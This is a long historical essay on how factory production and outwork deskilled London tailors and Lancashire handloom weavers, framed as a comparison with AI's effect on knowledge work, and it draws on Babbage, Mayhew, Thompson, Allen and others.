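# The deskilling of craft workers by factory production and of knowledge workers by automation: a historical comparison

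## What craft workers had and what deskilling means

Deskilling is the loss of skill from a job, a person or a whole trade. Historians use the word mainly for what happened between about 1780 and 1920, when employers in Britain and the United States split the work of tailors, weavers, shoemakers and other craft workers into separate operations and gave many of them to lower-paid workers or machines. Since about 2023 the word has come back for knowledge work, meaning paid work whose main product is text, code, designs, diagnoses, analysis or decisions. Writers, programmers, doctors and others are now handing parts of their work to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Comparing the two episodes requires knowing what craft workers had to lose, which was much more than manual skill.

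### The craft system

A craft is a trade in which a trained worker makes the whole product and decides how the work is done. In England a boy normally entered one in his early teens as an apprentice. The historian John Rule lists the usual terms in *The Experience of Labour in Eighteenth-Century English Industry* (1981). A signed contract, the indenture, tied the apprentice to one master for at least seven years. He lived in the master's house and got his keep but no wage, and the master could beat him if he misbehaved. Only those who had served their time had the right to practise the trade. The apprentice then became a journeyman, who worked for wages, and some journeymen later set up as masters with apprentices of their own. An act of 1563 made the seven years a legal requirement for every craft then in use in England and Wales. Parliament repealed that part of the act in 1814.

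Practice was a good deal looser. Judges disliked the act and narrowed it. They decided that it did not reach trades that had not existed in 1563, so cotton fell outside it, along with many of the trades of Birmingham and Wolverhampton, and they accepted seven years of working at a trade in place of a formal contract. Many weavers simply taught their sons. The word "master" had also acquired a second meaning. Some masters still bought their own materials and sold what they made. In a large number of trades, though, that kind of master had long gone, and the word now meant somebody who had mastered the craft but sold his labour to a merchant, working up the merchant's materials at home. So a good many craft workers had lost their independence in the market before any factory opened, while keeping their skill and some say over their time. (One West Country clothier had to apologise to his customers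 because his workers kept deserting him for the hay, then the corn, then the cider, for about a third of the year.)

A seven-year apprenticeship was probably longer than most trades took to learn. Adam Smith thought a person could learn even watchmaking in weeks, and a West Country clothier reckoned that a boy of sixteen who had grown up around yarn could learn the business in about a year. Neither was neutral, since Smith disapproved of apprenticeship and the clothier was an employer. But if they were even half right, much of the term served other purposes. It compensated the master with the apprentice's work. Francis Place, later a well-known London reformer, spent his apprenticeship largely supporting the family of the drunken breeches maker who was meant to be teaching him. The long term also limited the number of people in the trade. Families often paid a premium to place a son, and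 Minns and Wallis (2013), in *The price of human capital in a pre-industrial economy*, found that premiums varied partly with scarcity rents, the extra earnings that come from a trade being hard to enter.

A craft worker therefore had both an ability and a right to keep others out of his trade, and he regarded the two together as his property. Ten years after the repeal, cotton weavers in a badly depressed trade were still arguing that a weaver's qualifications belonged to him "as buildings and land are to others". A worker can lose the right without losing the ability. If a lower-paid worker takes over half the job, the right loses most of its value, but the craft worker is as able as before.

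Workers mostly defended the right themselves, since Rule puts prosecutions of unapprenticed journeymen at only a few a year in all of England. The London hatters struck against employers who took on such men, and sometimes attacked the men. In 1742 a crowd of hatters dragged a man named Cripps out of a public house, rode him through Southwark on a rail and beat him, and he died. He had in fact served an apprenticeship in Oxford. The hatters' rules outlasted the law. Asked in 1824 whether he could have more than two apprentices, a hat manufacturer replied that the laws of the land allowed it but "according to the regulations of the trade I could not". Historians still disagree about why apprenticeship survived the repeal in so many trades. *Apprenticeship and Deskilling in Britain, 1850–1914* contrasts those who see a long fight over control of the work with those, such as Charles More, who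 argue that training suited both employer and apprentice.

Trades also had customary prices, rates for a given piece of work that masters and men treated as settled. In *The Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), the English mathematician Charles Babbage, who had books to print, complained that pressmen charged by the 250 sheets, counted any smaller number as 250, and would take no other terms even for twenty or thirty copies. Customary prices came from bargaining as well as habit. *Masters and Journeymen* (1980), a history of nearly four hundred British labour disputes between 1717 and 1800, draws on rule books and written agreements, which show that masters and men were bargaining well before the factory age.

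Craft workers also had autonomy, meaning control over the method, pace, hours and standard of their own work. David Montgomery's *The Past and Future of Workers' Control* describes an American case from the 1880s. The window-glass workers, organised in a branch of the Knights of Labor, did not blow glass between 15 June and 15 September, when the furnace heat was hard to bear. They worked no faster than nine "rollers" (blown cylinders of glass) an hour, fixed the standard size of a cylinder, fined members for poor glass, and made the foremen join the union and obey it. Their weekly limit, or stint, was 48 boxes. When employers tried to break this limit, the workers offered to take a pay cut averaging 10 per cent to keep it, and they succeeded. Montgomery explains this partly by knowledge, since the blowers had learned things on the job that their employers did not know. But a blower with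 that knowledge could not have kept the limit alone, and Montgomery gives equal weight to a shared morality under which it was dishonourable to outproduce your workmates.

### Three senses of deskilling

People use the one word for three different changes, and a lot of argument about deskilling comes from mixing them up.

Job deskilling is a change in a job's content that reduces the training or judgment it needs. Watchmaking is an early example. Babbage reports testimony to a House of Commons committee that the trade had 102 distinct branches and that a boy learned only his master's branch. Only the watch-finisher, who put the parts together, could work in any department but his own.

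Skill loss is a decline in what a person can do, from lack of practice or from never having learned. Crowston and Bolici (2025), in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, cite a company whose accountants had relied for years on software that automated one of their procedures. When the company switched to less automated software, the accountants could not carry out the procedure themselves.

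Compositional deskilling is a fall in the share of skilled jobs in a trade or an economy, regardless of what happens to individual workers. Katz and Margo (2014), in *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor*, found it in American manufacturing, where the share of skilled artisans in the workforce fell between 1850 and 1910 while the shares of machine operatives and white-collar staff grew.

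These can move in opposite directions. Katz and Margo found no deskilling in the American economy as a whole over the same decades: the share of low-skilled jobs fell, the middle held steady, and the share of professional, technical and managerial jobs grew. This was partly because people were leaving farms. A farm labourer who became a machine operative lowered the average skill level in manufacturing, because operatives count as less skilled than artisans, but he may well have become more skilled himself. Operatives had real skills, though these took less time to learn. This is also why studies of deskilling can seem so contradictory. In *Deciphering Prometheus* (1983), the sociologist Kenneth Spenner noted that research on whole economies tended to find little net change in skill, while case studies of particular industries found sharp rises and falls. He attributed the confusion partly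 to researchers failing to separate changes in the mix of jobs from changes within jobs.

Displacement, as distinct from deskilling, is the loss of tasks, and sometimes of jobs, to a machine or to cheaper workers. It can happen without any change in the work. In the 1790s employers in calico printing, in the London printing trades and in the silk and watch trades of Coventry took on large numbers of outdoor apprentices, boys who lodged elsewhere and did journeymen's work for much lower pay. Rule thinks the evidence is strong that this put many skilled workers out of employment, though they were as able as before.

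Workers can also lose autonomy without losing skill. If the glass manufacturers had won, their blowers would have blown glass in the same way, but for longer and at a pace someone else set. Social scientists therefore measure autonomy and skill separately. The National Research Council's *The Changing Nature of Work* (1999), a survey of American jobs, treats a worker's discretion and the thinking a job requires as distinct dimensions. Spenner's *Skill* (1990) reports an emerging consensus around the same pair, though it counts both as parts of skill, a broader use of the word than the one here. Autonomy and skill do tend to change together. In the Australian survey data behind *Deskilling: a new discourse and some new evidence*, their trends are roughly parallel across the whole workforce but diverge sharply in some industries and occupations.

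### The Babbage principle

Employers had an obvious motive for dividing up a craft, because it let them pay for less skill. Babbage was the first English writer to explain this clearly, though he later found that an Italian economist, Gioja, had made the point in 1815. The division of labour means splitting the making of one product into operations done by different people. Smith had given three reasons why it makes goods cheaper: each worker becomes quicker, nobody loses time changing tasks, and people invent machines for the simple operations. Babbage accepted all three but thought Smith had missed the most important one. A craftsman who makes the whole article must be skilled enough for its hardest part, and the employer pays for that skill even while he is doing work a child could do. An employer who divides the work buys only the skill that each process needs.

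Babbage tested this on pins, Smith's own example. Four men, four women and two children made them, for daily wages ranging from 4½ pence for the boy who twisted the wire for the heads to 6 shillings (72 pence) for the man who whitened the finished pins. A pound of pins took a little over seven and a half hours of their combined labour and cost just under 13 pence in wages. The three best-paid operations took about a seventeenth of that time, while fixing on the heads, at 1 shilling and 3 pence a day, took more than half. If the man earning 6 shillings had done all the work at the same speed, the labour would have cost 46 pence. Babbage calls this three and three-quarter times as much, though his figures give a ratio nearer 3.6.

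The table is weak evidence about skill because Babbage infers skill from wages, and most of the low wages went to women and children. Women headed pins for 1 shilling and 3 pence, yet by his own account the usual number was ten to fifteen thousand a day, and a skilful operator could with great exertion head twenty thousand. Some of the saving therefore came from paying less for skill that the employer was using. The principle still works as a rule for cutting costs, but cheaper workers are not necessarily less skilled, and the records of a trade often give only the wage.

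In 1832 Babbage described how the idea had already been applied to knowledge work. During the French Revolution the engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce a vast set of mathematical tables, and after coming across Smith's chapter on pins he decided to divide the work in the same way. Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight competent calculators turned these into starting numbers and checked the results, and sixty to eighty others only added and subtracted. The method relied on a pattern found in many tables. In the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, for example, the gaps are 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the gaps between those gaps are always 2, so anyone who has the first few numbers can extend the table by addition. Nine-tenths of the adders knew no arithmetic beyond adding and subtracting, and they usually made fewer mistakes than people who knew more. Babbage expected his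 calculating engine to replace all the adders.

To illustrate the principle with invented figures, suppose a coat takes 20 hours to make. Four of those hours need a tailor, at 6 pence an hour, and the other sixteen are plain sewing, at 2 pence an hour. If a tailor makes the whole coat, the labour costs 20 × 6 = 120 pence. If the employer uses the tailor for only the four skilled hours, it costs 4 × 6 + 16 × 2 = 56 pence, a drop of 53 per cent without faster sewing or new machinery. In general, if a fraction *s* of the hours needs the skilled worker, and the lower wage is a fraction *r* of the skilled one, dividing the job reduces the labour cost to *s* + (1 − *s*)*r* of the original. For the coat, that is 0.2 + 0.8 × ⅓, or about 0.47. The smaller the share of the work that needs high skill, the more an employer gains by separating it out.

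The tailor now spends four hours on each coat instead of twenty, so sales must rise fivefold before tailors as a group have as much tailoring as before. Demand would have to respond strongly to price for that to happen. If the employer passed on the whole saving and customers paid only for labour, each successive 1 per cent cut in price would have to raise sales by a little over 2 per cent. If each coat also contained 120 pence of cloth, the price would fall only from 240 pence to 176, and each 1 per cent cut would have to raise sales by more than 5 per cent. If customers kept spending the same total on labour-only coats, sales would slightly more than double. The trade as a whole would then have over twice as many hours of work as before, while the tailors would have 43 per cent of theirs.

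A tailor who fills the gap with plain sewing earns 56 pence for the 20 hours that used to bring him 120, and the employer saves exactly what he loses. He can still make a whole coat, but his apprentices may never learn to if the employer can hire people who know only seams. Babbage expected this division of work to lower wages. A single process is quick to learn and soon earns money, so more parents put their children to it, the number of workers rises and pay falls. The history of London's tailors is more complicated than this example, since they had been dividing cutting from sewing among themselves long before the factories. Andrew Ure, Karl Marx and Harry Braverman continued the wider argument over what Babbage's principle does to workers. Even so, the example suggests what to ask about any trade or profession whose work is divided in a similar way.

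1. Which part of the work did the workers lose? A tailor who loses the sixteen plain hours is still a tailor. One who loses the other four is competing with everybody.
2. Who received it? Boys on a third of the wage, women working at home and owners of machines are different rivals, and they leave different openings.
3. What else could the displaced workers do? A man trained in one of the 102 branches of watchmaking had far less to fall back on than a watch-finisher.
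4. How much did demand grow, and was it enough to make up for the smaller share of each product that the skilled workers kept?
5. What power did they have? The London hatters could still hold down the number of apprentices ten years after Parliament dropped the law. The check weavers of Manchester, whose cotton trade the law had never covered, resolved in 1759 to petition for its protection, and before they could present the petition several of them were standing trial for conspiracy.

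## London tailors and the ready-made trade, 1720–1867

For about a century, the journeymen tailors of London largely decided who worked in the better shops, the length of the working day and the pay, although Parliament twice legislated against them. Few other workers in the country had as much control over their trade. By 1834 they had lost most of it, although tailors still sewed every seam by hand.

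### The houses of call

In February 1721 the master tailors of London and Westminster complained to the House of Commons that their journeymen had combined against them. The men wanted 12 shillings and 9 pence a week instead of 10 shillings and 9 pence, and to stop work at eight in the evening instead of nine. Galton's *Select Documents Illustrating the History of Trade Unionism* (1896) puts the number of men at 15,000, but the masters' petition, which it reprints, gives "seven thousand and upwards". The larger number appears in the masters' later complaints of 1744 and 1800.

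Parliament responded with an act that fixed tailors' hours and wages and outlawed agreements to change them, and passed a second act in 1768. Neither was effective for long, partly because the masters broke them too. According to a pamphlet of 1771, a master who wanted to keep a good worker paid him the legal wage on Saturday and left another three shillings "in some place where he knows where to find it". When the masters threatened in 1800 to prosecute the men for conspiracy, the men threatened to prosecute the masters for overpaying.

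The men's bargaining power came from the house of call, a public house where tailors looking for work signed a book. A master who needed men had to take them in the order they had signed. The trade was very seasonal. Parssinen and Prothero, in *The London Tailors' Strike of 1834*, estimate that there was twice as much work from April to June as from August to October, and that even in a prosperous year a tailor could be idle for five months. The clubs that met at the houses therefore demanded higher pay in April, when masters were short of men, and then collected money to support members through the slack months. Few other London trades paid relief to their unemployed. The houses also assured masters of good work by excluding any man about whom masters complained three times. The big West End employers, who made bespoke clothes (sewn to one customer's measure), often granted a rise to keep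 the best workmen.

These tailors worked for a day wage, and the "Log" set how much work a skilled man should do for it. Slacking carried a stigma, and no man was allowed to do a day and a half's work while another sat in the public house waiting for a call. Masters distrusted this arrangement, and in 1810 their committee complained that the men had been taking longer over every garment since the last wage rise. The committee also said that if an employer broke the men's rules, the houses of call sent him no workers for a month after the first offence and for two months after the second, and that after a third he might as well close his shop.

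As opposition grew among the smaller masters in the 1790s, the clubs became more secretive and came under the "Town", a secret executive of five members. In 1818 Francis Place, a reformer who had trained as a breeches maker and become a master tailor, described a system in which each club sent a delegate to a central council and most members did not know their own delegate's name.

Wages peaked in 1813 at 36 shillings for six twelve-hour days, or 6 pence an hour. That was more than three times the 1721 wage, for a shorter day. But wartime prices had risen faster than wages. Place calculated that since 1794 a tailor's weekly wage had bought, on average, over seven fewer quartern loaves (about four pounds each) than before.

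Most journeymen tailors were skilled at sewing and little else. A 1747 guide to the London trades claimed that not one journeyman in ten could cut out a pair of breeches, because the foreman measured the customer and cut the cloth. A large master might send to a house of call for ten men and a "captain", who shared out the work, and Place sometimes had six men working on one coat. The trade had therefore already divided its labour, but the clubs kept pay for plain sewing close to pay for the finest. An employer who followed the Babbage principle, paying the lowest wage possible for each operation, had a lot to gain if he could find workers outside the houses.

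### Flints and dungs

Many London tailors worked outside the clubs. Club men called themselves "flints" and called the others "dungs". The names are at least as old as a farce of 1767 in which the two sides fight a pitched battle in the Strand. When a theatre revived it in 1805, tailors took offence and rioted. Parssinen and Prothero date the growth in the dungs' numbers from 1793 and attribute it to the flints' insistence on a high standard of work, with heavy fines, which drove men out and left them bitter. Galton suggests that the first dungs may instead have been men who had never served an apprenticeship.

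The dungs had some organisation of their own. Past Tense's *Today in London striking history 1834 huge London tailors strike begins* (2019) quotes Place's count of more than thirty flint houses and nine or ten dung houses. Perhaps neither group included most of the trade. In 1811 an MP who wanted a new law against the tailors told the Commons that 4,000 of the 24,000 in the capital were in a regular combination. He had reason to make the combination sound alarming, so the true share may have been smaller.

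Many dungs took piecework, meaning payment by the garment, which the flints refused. Day wages gave a man no reason to rush, but a pieceworker could earn more by sewing until midnight, which left less work for others. This mattered little during the French wars, when there was work for everyone. When the wars ended, demand for labour fell, and according to Parssinen and Prothero the dungs' organisation collapsed and they began undercutting the flints. The flints kept their rate of 6 pence an hour but worked fewer hours. Place, however, thought the two groups' wages had drawn closer and that they usually supported each other in strikes.

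The clubs also ranked their members. Journeymen testified in 1801 that each house kept three books, that a man's place in them depended on how long he had lived in London, and that nobody on the third book got work until everyone on the first two had it. Some men therefore paid their twopence a week to a flint house while waiting behind others for work.

### Contracts, slop-shops and sweaters

The war had also brought in a different kind of employer, the contractor. Charles Kingsley, in *Cheap Clothes and Nasty* (1850), quotes a working tailor who remembered that forty years earlier the only contracts were government ones, for "slops", cheap ready-made clothes for the navy, the army and the slaves of the West Indies. The contractors had little use for the houses of call, and towards the end of the war they began to hire women, whom the men had long kept out. Kingsley was a clergyman writing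 a polemic. It has antisemitic passages, and its interviews come from a newspaper, the *Morning Chronicle*, but other accounts of the trade describe the same course of events.

By the early 1820s, slop-shops and show-shops controlled much of the trade. Slop-shops sold ready-made clothes, and show-shops sold other cheap clothing from behind large windows. Their owners were often not tailors and did not need much of a workshop. They gave their orders to small masters, known as "sweaters", who had to bid against one another for the work. Some sweaters worked at home with only their families. Others hired women and children for 3 to 8 shillings a week, often from six in the morning to ten at night, or passed the work to journeymen who sewed it in their own lodgings.

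A journeyman who worked at home paid for his own candles, thread and the fire to heat his irons, all of which a proper workshop supplied, and he lost time fetching and returning the work. His earnings could range from 4 shillings a day to one shilling for fourteen hours or more. He made up for low prices for his work by working longer and having his wife and children sew, which added to the competition that had lowered those prices.

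Piecework also shifted the cost of the slack season from masters to workers. One of Kingsley's tailors explained that under day wages, no master kept more men than he could keep busy, because he had to pay them even when they were idle. Under piecework, an idle man cost him nothing. This tailor's shop kept forty men so that it could fill any order immediately, though the tailor thought twelve would be enough. A man who left the premises lost his chance of the next job.

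The depression of 1826 drained the flints' unemployment fund. In 1827 they struck against the employment of women and lost, the London tailors' first defeat in a strike for at least sixty years. They lost another strike in 1830.

### The 1834 strike

Trade recovered in 1833, and in November the tailors founded a new union, the Grand Lodge of Operative Tailors, on a plan that reversed much of the old one. It admitted both flints and dungs. Much of what historians know about it comes from a police spy, probably a tailor named Abel Hall, who joined, blindfolded, in a batch of 130 men in February 1834 and then reported on the meetings.

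The union's demands addressed the ways its members had lost control of the trade. Employers would have to provide workshops and have all work done there, ending sweaters' garrets and cheap sewing by women at home. Day wages would replace piecework, and one book would cover the whole trade, with no preference for senior men. The working day would be ten hours from April to July and eight for the rest of the year, to share out the work. The men had first discussed an eight-hour day all year at 9 pence an hour.

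On these terms, flints with steady work would have lost money. At the old rate they earned 36 shillings for a 72-hour week. Hall reported in early April that the union would ask for 8 pence an hour, which would have brought them 40 shillings a week in the summer months and 32 in the others, an average of 34 shillings and 8 pence. By May the union was defending 6 shillings a day, or about 7 pence an hour over ten hours, and at that rate their loss would have been a good deal larger. But very few tailors had steady work. One who earned 36 shillings a week and was idle for five months of the year averaged 21 shillings a week. G. Batson, a union spokesman, claimed that the shorter day would employ a sixth more men in summer and a third more for the rest of the year. His figures were too low, because those fractions are the share of hours removed. Cutting twelve hours to ten makes room for a fifth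 more men, and cutting twelve to eight makes room for half as many again, provided that customers order as much as before.

The union sent its terms to the masters on 25 April and struck on the 28th. Estimates of the number of strikers range from about 7,000 to 20,000. The masters met at once, collected hundreds of signatures against the demands and brought in French and German tailors. Within days some had set women, who had long made trousers and waistcoats, to making coats. *The Times* attacked the strikers for wanting equal pay regardless of skill, though the union had already agreed that old and slower men, who could not keep up with the Log, should be paid less.

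Money ran out quickly. Strike pay was meant to be 10 shillings a week, but it fell to about 8 in the second week and stopped in the third. Somebody embezzled part of the funds, and thieves robbed the workshop that the union had opened to sell clothes directly to the public. The tailors had helped to found the Grand National Consolidated Trades Union, a federation of trades, largely because they expected it to back them in a strike like this one. The federation ordered a levy of 1 shilling and 6 pence on every member, but few paid. Robert Owen, the reformer whom its executive revered, had already dismissed strikes for wages as "little petty proceedings". Parssinen and Prothero argue that he and his circle mistook the tailors' plan to reorganise the trade for a pay claim.

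Towards the end of May the men apparently agreed to go back on the old terms. The masters then voted by 532 to 8 to take back only those who signed "the document", a promise to leave the union for good. Place, though a master, argued against it. The masters' demand prolonged the strike into June, but the builders' union refused to help. The tailors left the Consolidated Union, which never recovered, and the men gradually went back to work as best they could.

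It is unclear how far the flints were to blame for their own defeat. Their exclusiveness worked very well while masters had nowhere else to get good clothes made. It won them the twelve-hour day, the 6 pence rate and relief when they were out of work, and one of their clubs paid sick members 16 shillings a week. But it also meant that contractors could hire every tailor they turned away for less, and they admitted other tailors only when they were already losing. An open union in 1800 might not have done better, though, because the trade was seasonal. A union that took in every tailor in London would have had to support thousands of idle men each autumn or watch them take low-paid work. Nor could any union have made the army and the poor pay West End prices. The strike of 1834 is weak evidence either way, because the open union was five months old when it struck and had very little money.

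### Honourable and dishonourable work

Some houses of call survived in the West End. Flints had been known as "honourable men" since at least 1801, and by 1850 tailors spoke of an "honourable" trade, which worked on the master's premises at the old rate, and a "dishonourable" one. Kingsley, using figures from the *Morning Chronicle*, reported 60 honourable shops in the West End against more than 400 dishonourable ones, and hardly any honourable shops in the East End. By the same figures, the honourable trade was losing 150 journeymen a year and would be gone in twenty years, which implies that about 3,000 men were left in it, a seventh of the 21,000 journeymen in the whole trade. Dishonourable shops paid 9 to 22 shillings for work that paid 24 to 36 in honourable ones, and the sweaters took their share out of the lower sum.

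In *Letter VI* of his *Morning Chronicle* series (November 1849), the journalist Henry Mayhew described a visit to slop workers, who sewed cheap ready-made clothes. He had asked a large slop-seller for its price list so that he could check the workers' accounts, but the firm put him off. In a back room about eight feet square, he found seven men sewing on the floor. One had worked from seven in the morning until eleven at night all week and expected 13 shillings. He would keep 7 shillings and 3 pence after buying thread and trimmings and paying the sweater, the middleman who employed him, 4 shillings for his bed, tea and coffee. He and his workmates said that a regular journeyman could earn 30 shillings in the time it took them to earn 13. The regular rate was 6 pence an hour, as it had been in 1813.

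These men had kept their skill but lost their old rates of pay and any say over their hours. They told Mayhew that they had been far better off in the regular trade, and they were still making dress coats and frock coats that took two and a half days each. A tailor in Kingsley's pamphlet says that he and his workmates had all worked in the honourable trade. It is harder to tell what happened to the next generation, because the sources for the trade as a whole cover wages and numbers of shops but contain little about what a boy learned in a sweater's garret. Kingsley and Mayhew also set out to find misery, and Kingsley's evidence comes from men at protest meetings. But exaggeration cannot explain the whole gap between 13 shillings and 30.

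### The women's side

This history looks different for women, because the flints' control had depended on keeping them out of the trade. The masters complained in 1810 that the clubs would punish an employer who gave his sister even the lightest garment to sew, even if her family was starving. They also pointed out that a journeyman's wife and daughters could not earn a shilling at the trade he was best able to teach them. The masters wanted cheaper labour, but the rule did exist, and the 1834 demand for work on the premises would have had much the same effect on women who took in tailoring at home.

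Women in the slop trade earned very little. Mayhew asked his guide to introduce him to one of the most industrious and provident needlewomen in the trade, so her earnings are unlikely to be the worst. She sewed shirts, trousers and waterproof coats from eight in the morning until ten at night and earned 4 shillings and 6 pence to 5 shillings a week. Trimmings cost her 1 shilling and 6 pence, candles 6 pence and coal for pressing 9 pence, which left her about 2 shillings and 6 pence at most. In her nineteen years in the trade, the price for sewing the best trousers had fallen by about two-fifths and the price for shirts by half or more, for example from a shilling to 6 pence.

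She blamed the number of women competing for the work. It took about three months to learn, and mothers who did not want their daughters to become domestic servants had them learn it instead, though she thought low pay was driving many of the girls into prostitution. A few women profited from the system, and she reckoned that a sweater with a dozen people working for her cleared £1 or more a week.

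### The sewing machine

All of this was hand sewing. The French tailor Barthélemy Thimonnier had built a working sewing machine by 1830, and he installed about eighty of them in a Paris workshop to make army uniforms. Tailors who feared for their living broke in and wrecked the machines. Sources most often date the attack to 1831, but some give 1830 or 1841.

Practical sewing machines spread from the United States in the 1850s. Wheeler and Wilson, an American manufacturer, advertised that a man's shirt took about fourteen and a half hours to make by hand and an hour and a quarter by machine. The hand-sewing figure is believable for good work, since Mayhew's needlewoman could finish only one of her best shirts in a fourteen-hour day. She could make three cheap ones in the same time, however, so the machine saved far fewer hours on the goods that the slop-shops mostly sold.

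Contractors and sweaters had already reorganised London tailoring when the sewing machine arrived. They had outworkers and a market for ready-made clothes, and the tailors' clubs that might have refused to work with the machine had disappeared or shrunk into sickness and burial societies. In Leeds in the late 1850s, the clothier John Barran also mechanised cutting by adapting a band knife to cut many layers of cloth at once.

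Tailors' unions revived in the 1860s. In March 1866, delegates from 67 local societies met in Manchester and formed a national union, which the London men did not join at first. In 1867 the Londoners struck by themselves for a uniform log. The old Log was the work a man owed for a day's pay, whereas the new one listed the hours a master had to allow for each garment, at a fixed hourly rate. In effect the men had accepted piecework and were bargaining over the price. The masters refused a single list for all of London. The strike lasted months, a court convicted several of its leaders over the picketing, and the men lost.

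Within a few years the London union had joined the national society. At the end of 1894 the society had 15,540 members in England and Ireland, about as many as the masters had once claimed for London alone.

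## Handloom weavers and the Luddites, 1780–1850

The London tailors lost control of their trade to lower-paid workers who used the same tools. Power looms eventually destroyed the trade of Lancashire's cotton weavers, the textbook case of workers replaced by a machine, but most of the fall in the weavers' pay came while there were still few of these looms. Around 1800 a good weaver, working at home on a handloom, earned two or three times as much as a labourer. By 1820 weavers' pay had more than halved, and it kept falling.

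### Cheap yarn and scarce weavers

Spinners turn raw cotton into yarn, and weavers turn yarn into cloth. Until the 1760s spinning took far more labour than weaving. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) cites estimates that 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours to spin in the early 1700s, 2,000 hours after Samuel Crompton's spinning mule appeared around 1780, and 300 hours by about 1795. Many women who had spun at home lost their work to the machines. But all the extra yarn still had to be woven by hand, so merchants competed for weavers. The number of handloom weavers in cotton rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806, and many of the newcomers were former spinners.

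William Radcliffe, a Lancashire manufacturer, called the years from 1788 to 1803 the "golden age of this great trade" in a memoir reprinted by Fordham University. Robert Allen's *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2016) dates the prosperity later. It estimates weavers' incomes by subtracting the cost of the yarn and the merchant's expenses from the price of a piece of cloth. By this measure, weavers of a standard medium-grade cloth earned no more than building labourers in the early 1790s, but pulled ahead in the late 1790s and stayed ahead for about twenty years.

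A merchant supplied the yarn and paid by the piece, so the weaver decided when to work. Allen assumes a five-day week, because weavers took "Saint Monday" off as well as Sunday. Young children wound bobbins, older ones looked for faults in the cloth, and wives wove between household tasks.

It is less clear how much skill the weavers had. Acemoglu and Johnson call them skilled artisans but also describe weaving as easily learned and cheap to take up. Most of the new work was plain calico. The apprenticeship law did not cover cotton, and the weavers had no clubs like the tailors', so they could not stop others from joining the trade. As a result, their high pay lasted only as long as the shortage of weavers.

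### The fall in pay

Acemoglu and Johnson rely mainly on wage and employment figures that G. H. Wood compiled in 1910, and on counts of power looms from nineteenth-century reports. Earnings are in pence a week, not adjusted for prices.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Weavers' earnings | Cotton factory workers | Factory wage | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | – | 60,000 | – | – |
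| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 | 90,000 | 121 | few |
| 1813 | 212,000 | – | 107,000 | – | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 | 126,000 | 124 | 14,150 |

In 1806 a weaver earned twice as much as a factory worker, but by 1820 he earned 20 per cent less. (Acemoglu and Johnson put the gap at more than 25 per cent, but in their own figures the factory worker earned 25 per cent more than the weaver.) By 1830 the weaver's earnings had fallen to 75 pence. These are averages, and individual earnings varied a lot because weavers were paid by the piece. Piece rates fell further than earnings, since weavers worked longer hours as rates dropped. By one common estimate, weavers earned 40 shillings for a four-day week in the golden age, but by the 1830s they worked six days of fourteen to sixteen hours for a fraction of that.

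Acemoglu and Johnson estimate that handloom weavers' real wages fell to about a quarter of their peak, though the exact fraction depends on which years count as the peak. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated how much food a weaver's weekly earnings would buy. The average across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat fell from 281 pounds in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–1825, a little over a third as much. The committee sat because weavers had petitioned for help, and Duncan Bythell, in *The Handloom Weavers*, warns that they may have exaggerated. But Bythell calls the decline in their piece rates "spectacular", and reports from people with no sympathy for the weavers describe the same poverty.

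### Why so few left

While their pay collapsed, the number of weavers kept rising, to about 240,000 in 1820, and stayed at that level until 1831. Factory workers in cotton did not outnumber them until 1833, according to MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026). E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) gives a figure of 213,000 cotton handloom weavers for that year, more than the 191,671 adults in all the cotton, wool and silk mills together.

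For most of this period weavers had few other jobs to go to. In 1820 the cotton factories employed about 11,000 people in weaving and 115,000 in spinning, and the mills preferred women and children, who cost less. Coal miners in Northumberland earned no more in 1822 than in 1800. Going back to the land was hard because enclosure had taken much of the common land that poor families had used.

The factories were also unpleasant places to work. Thompson reprints a journeyman cotton spinner's address to the public, written during a strike in Manchester in 1818. He wrote that spinners worked from five in the morning until eight or nine at night, locked in hot rooms, with three-quarters of an hour for dinner. Anyone a few minutes late lost a quarter of a day's pay. Spinners could not easily leave, because the large masters had agreed not to hire a man until they knew that his last master had discharged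 him. The writer envied shoemakers, joiners and tailors, who could travel and find work in any town. He wanted public sympathy for the strike, but weavers would have heard similar stories from their neighbours.

Many weavers also valued their independence. Thompson thought that they held out against the power-loom sheds "until poverty broke down all defences", because a man who entered a mill became a servant, or a "hand", however poor he had been before. The economic historian David Landes put their reluctance down to obstinacy. Their reluctance is hard to separate from the shortage of factory jobs. Factory employment began to grow quickly in the early 1820s, but the number of handloom weavers did not fall until the 1830s, so a lack of jobs cannot fully explain why they stayed at the handloom. But most of the new jobs were for weavers' wives and children.

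The weaver's control over his own time made deliveries unpredictable for his employer. William Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution* quotes an account from about 1840 in which an employer of cottage weavers could never tell to within two or three weeks when all his cloth would come back, while a power-loom manufacturer could promise a delivery date. Some employers gathered hand weavers into supervised workshops to get the same regularity without power looms.

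### How much the power loom explains

The MIT Initiative's summary attributes the collapse in wages to the spread of the power loom between 1800 and 1820, but this is hard to reconcile with the loom counts in the table.

Allen estimates that a good hand weaver averaged 65 picks (passes of the shuttle) a minute, allowing for stoppages, over a week of 47½ hours. By about 1820 power looms averaged much the same, but factories ran them for twelve to fourteen hours a day. At thirteen hours a day, six days a week, one power loom did the work of about 1.6 good hand weavers. The 14,150 power looms of 1820 could therefore do the work of about 23,000 good weavers, when there were 240,000 handloom weavers. Even if the average weaver produced only half as much as a good one, the looms replaced fewer than one weaver in five. In 1813 they could do the work of fewer than 4,000 good weavers, when there were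 212,000 handloom weavers. But by 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 power looms, which were also faster and could do the work of around 190,000 good weavers.

The timing of the wage fall also suggests a cause other than the power loom. Cunningham reports that by 1808 cotton weavers were earning about half what they had in 1800. Acemoglu and Johnson put the average wage across the cotton industry at 150 pence in 1815. If factory workers were then earning about 120 pence, weavers must have been earning around 165. On that estimate, just over half of the fall between 1806 and 1820 had happened by 1815, when power looms did at most a few per cent of the weaving.

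Overcrowding explains a good part of the fall in handloom weavers' piece rates. High pay drew people into a trade that anyone could enter, and the workforce grew by 30 per cent between 1806 and 1820. Like tailors who took piecework home, weavers responded to falling rates by weaving more cloth, which pushed rates down further.

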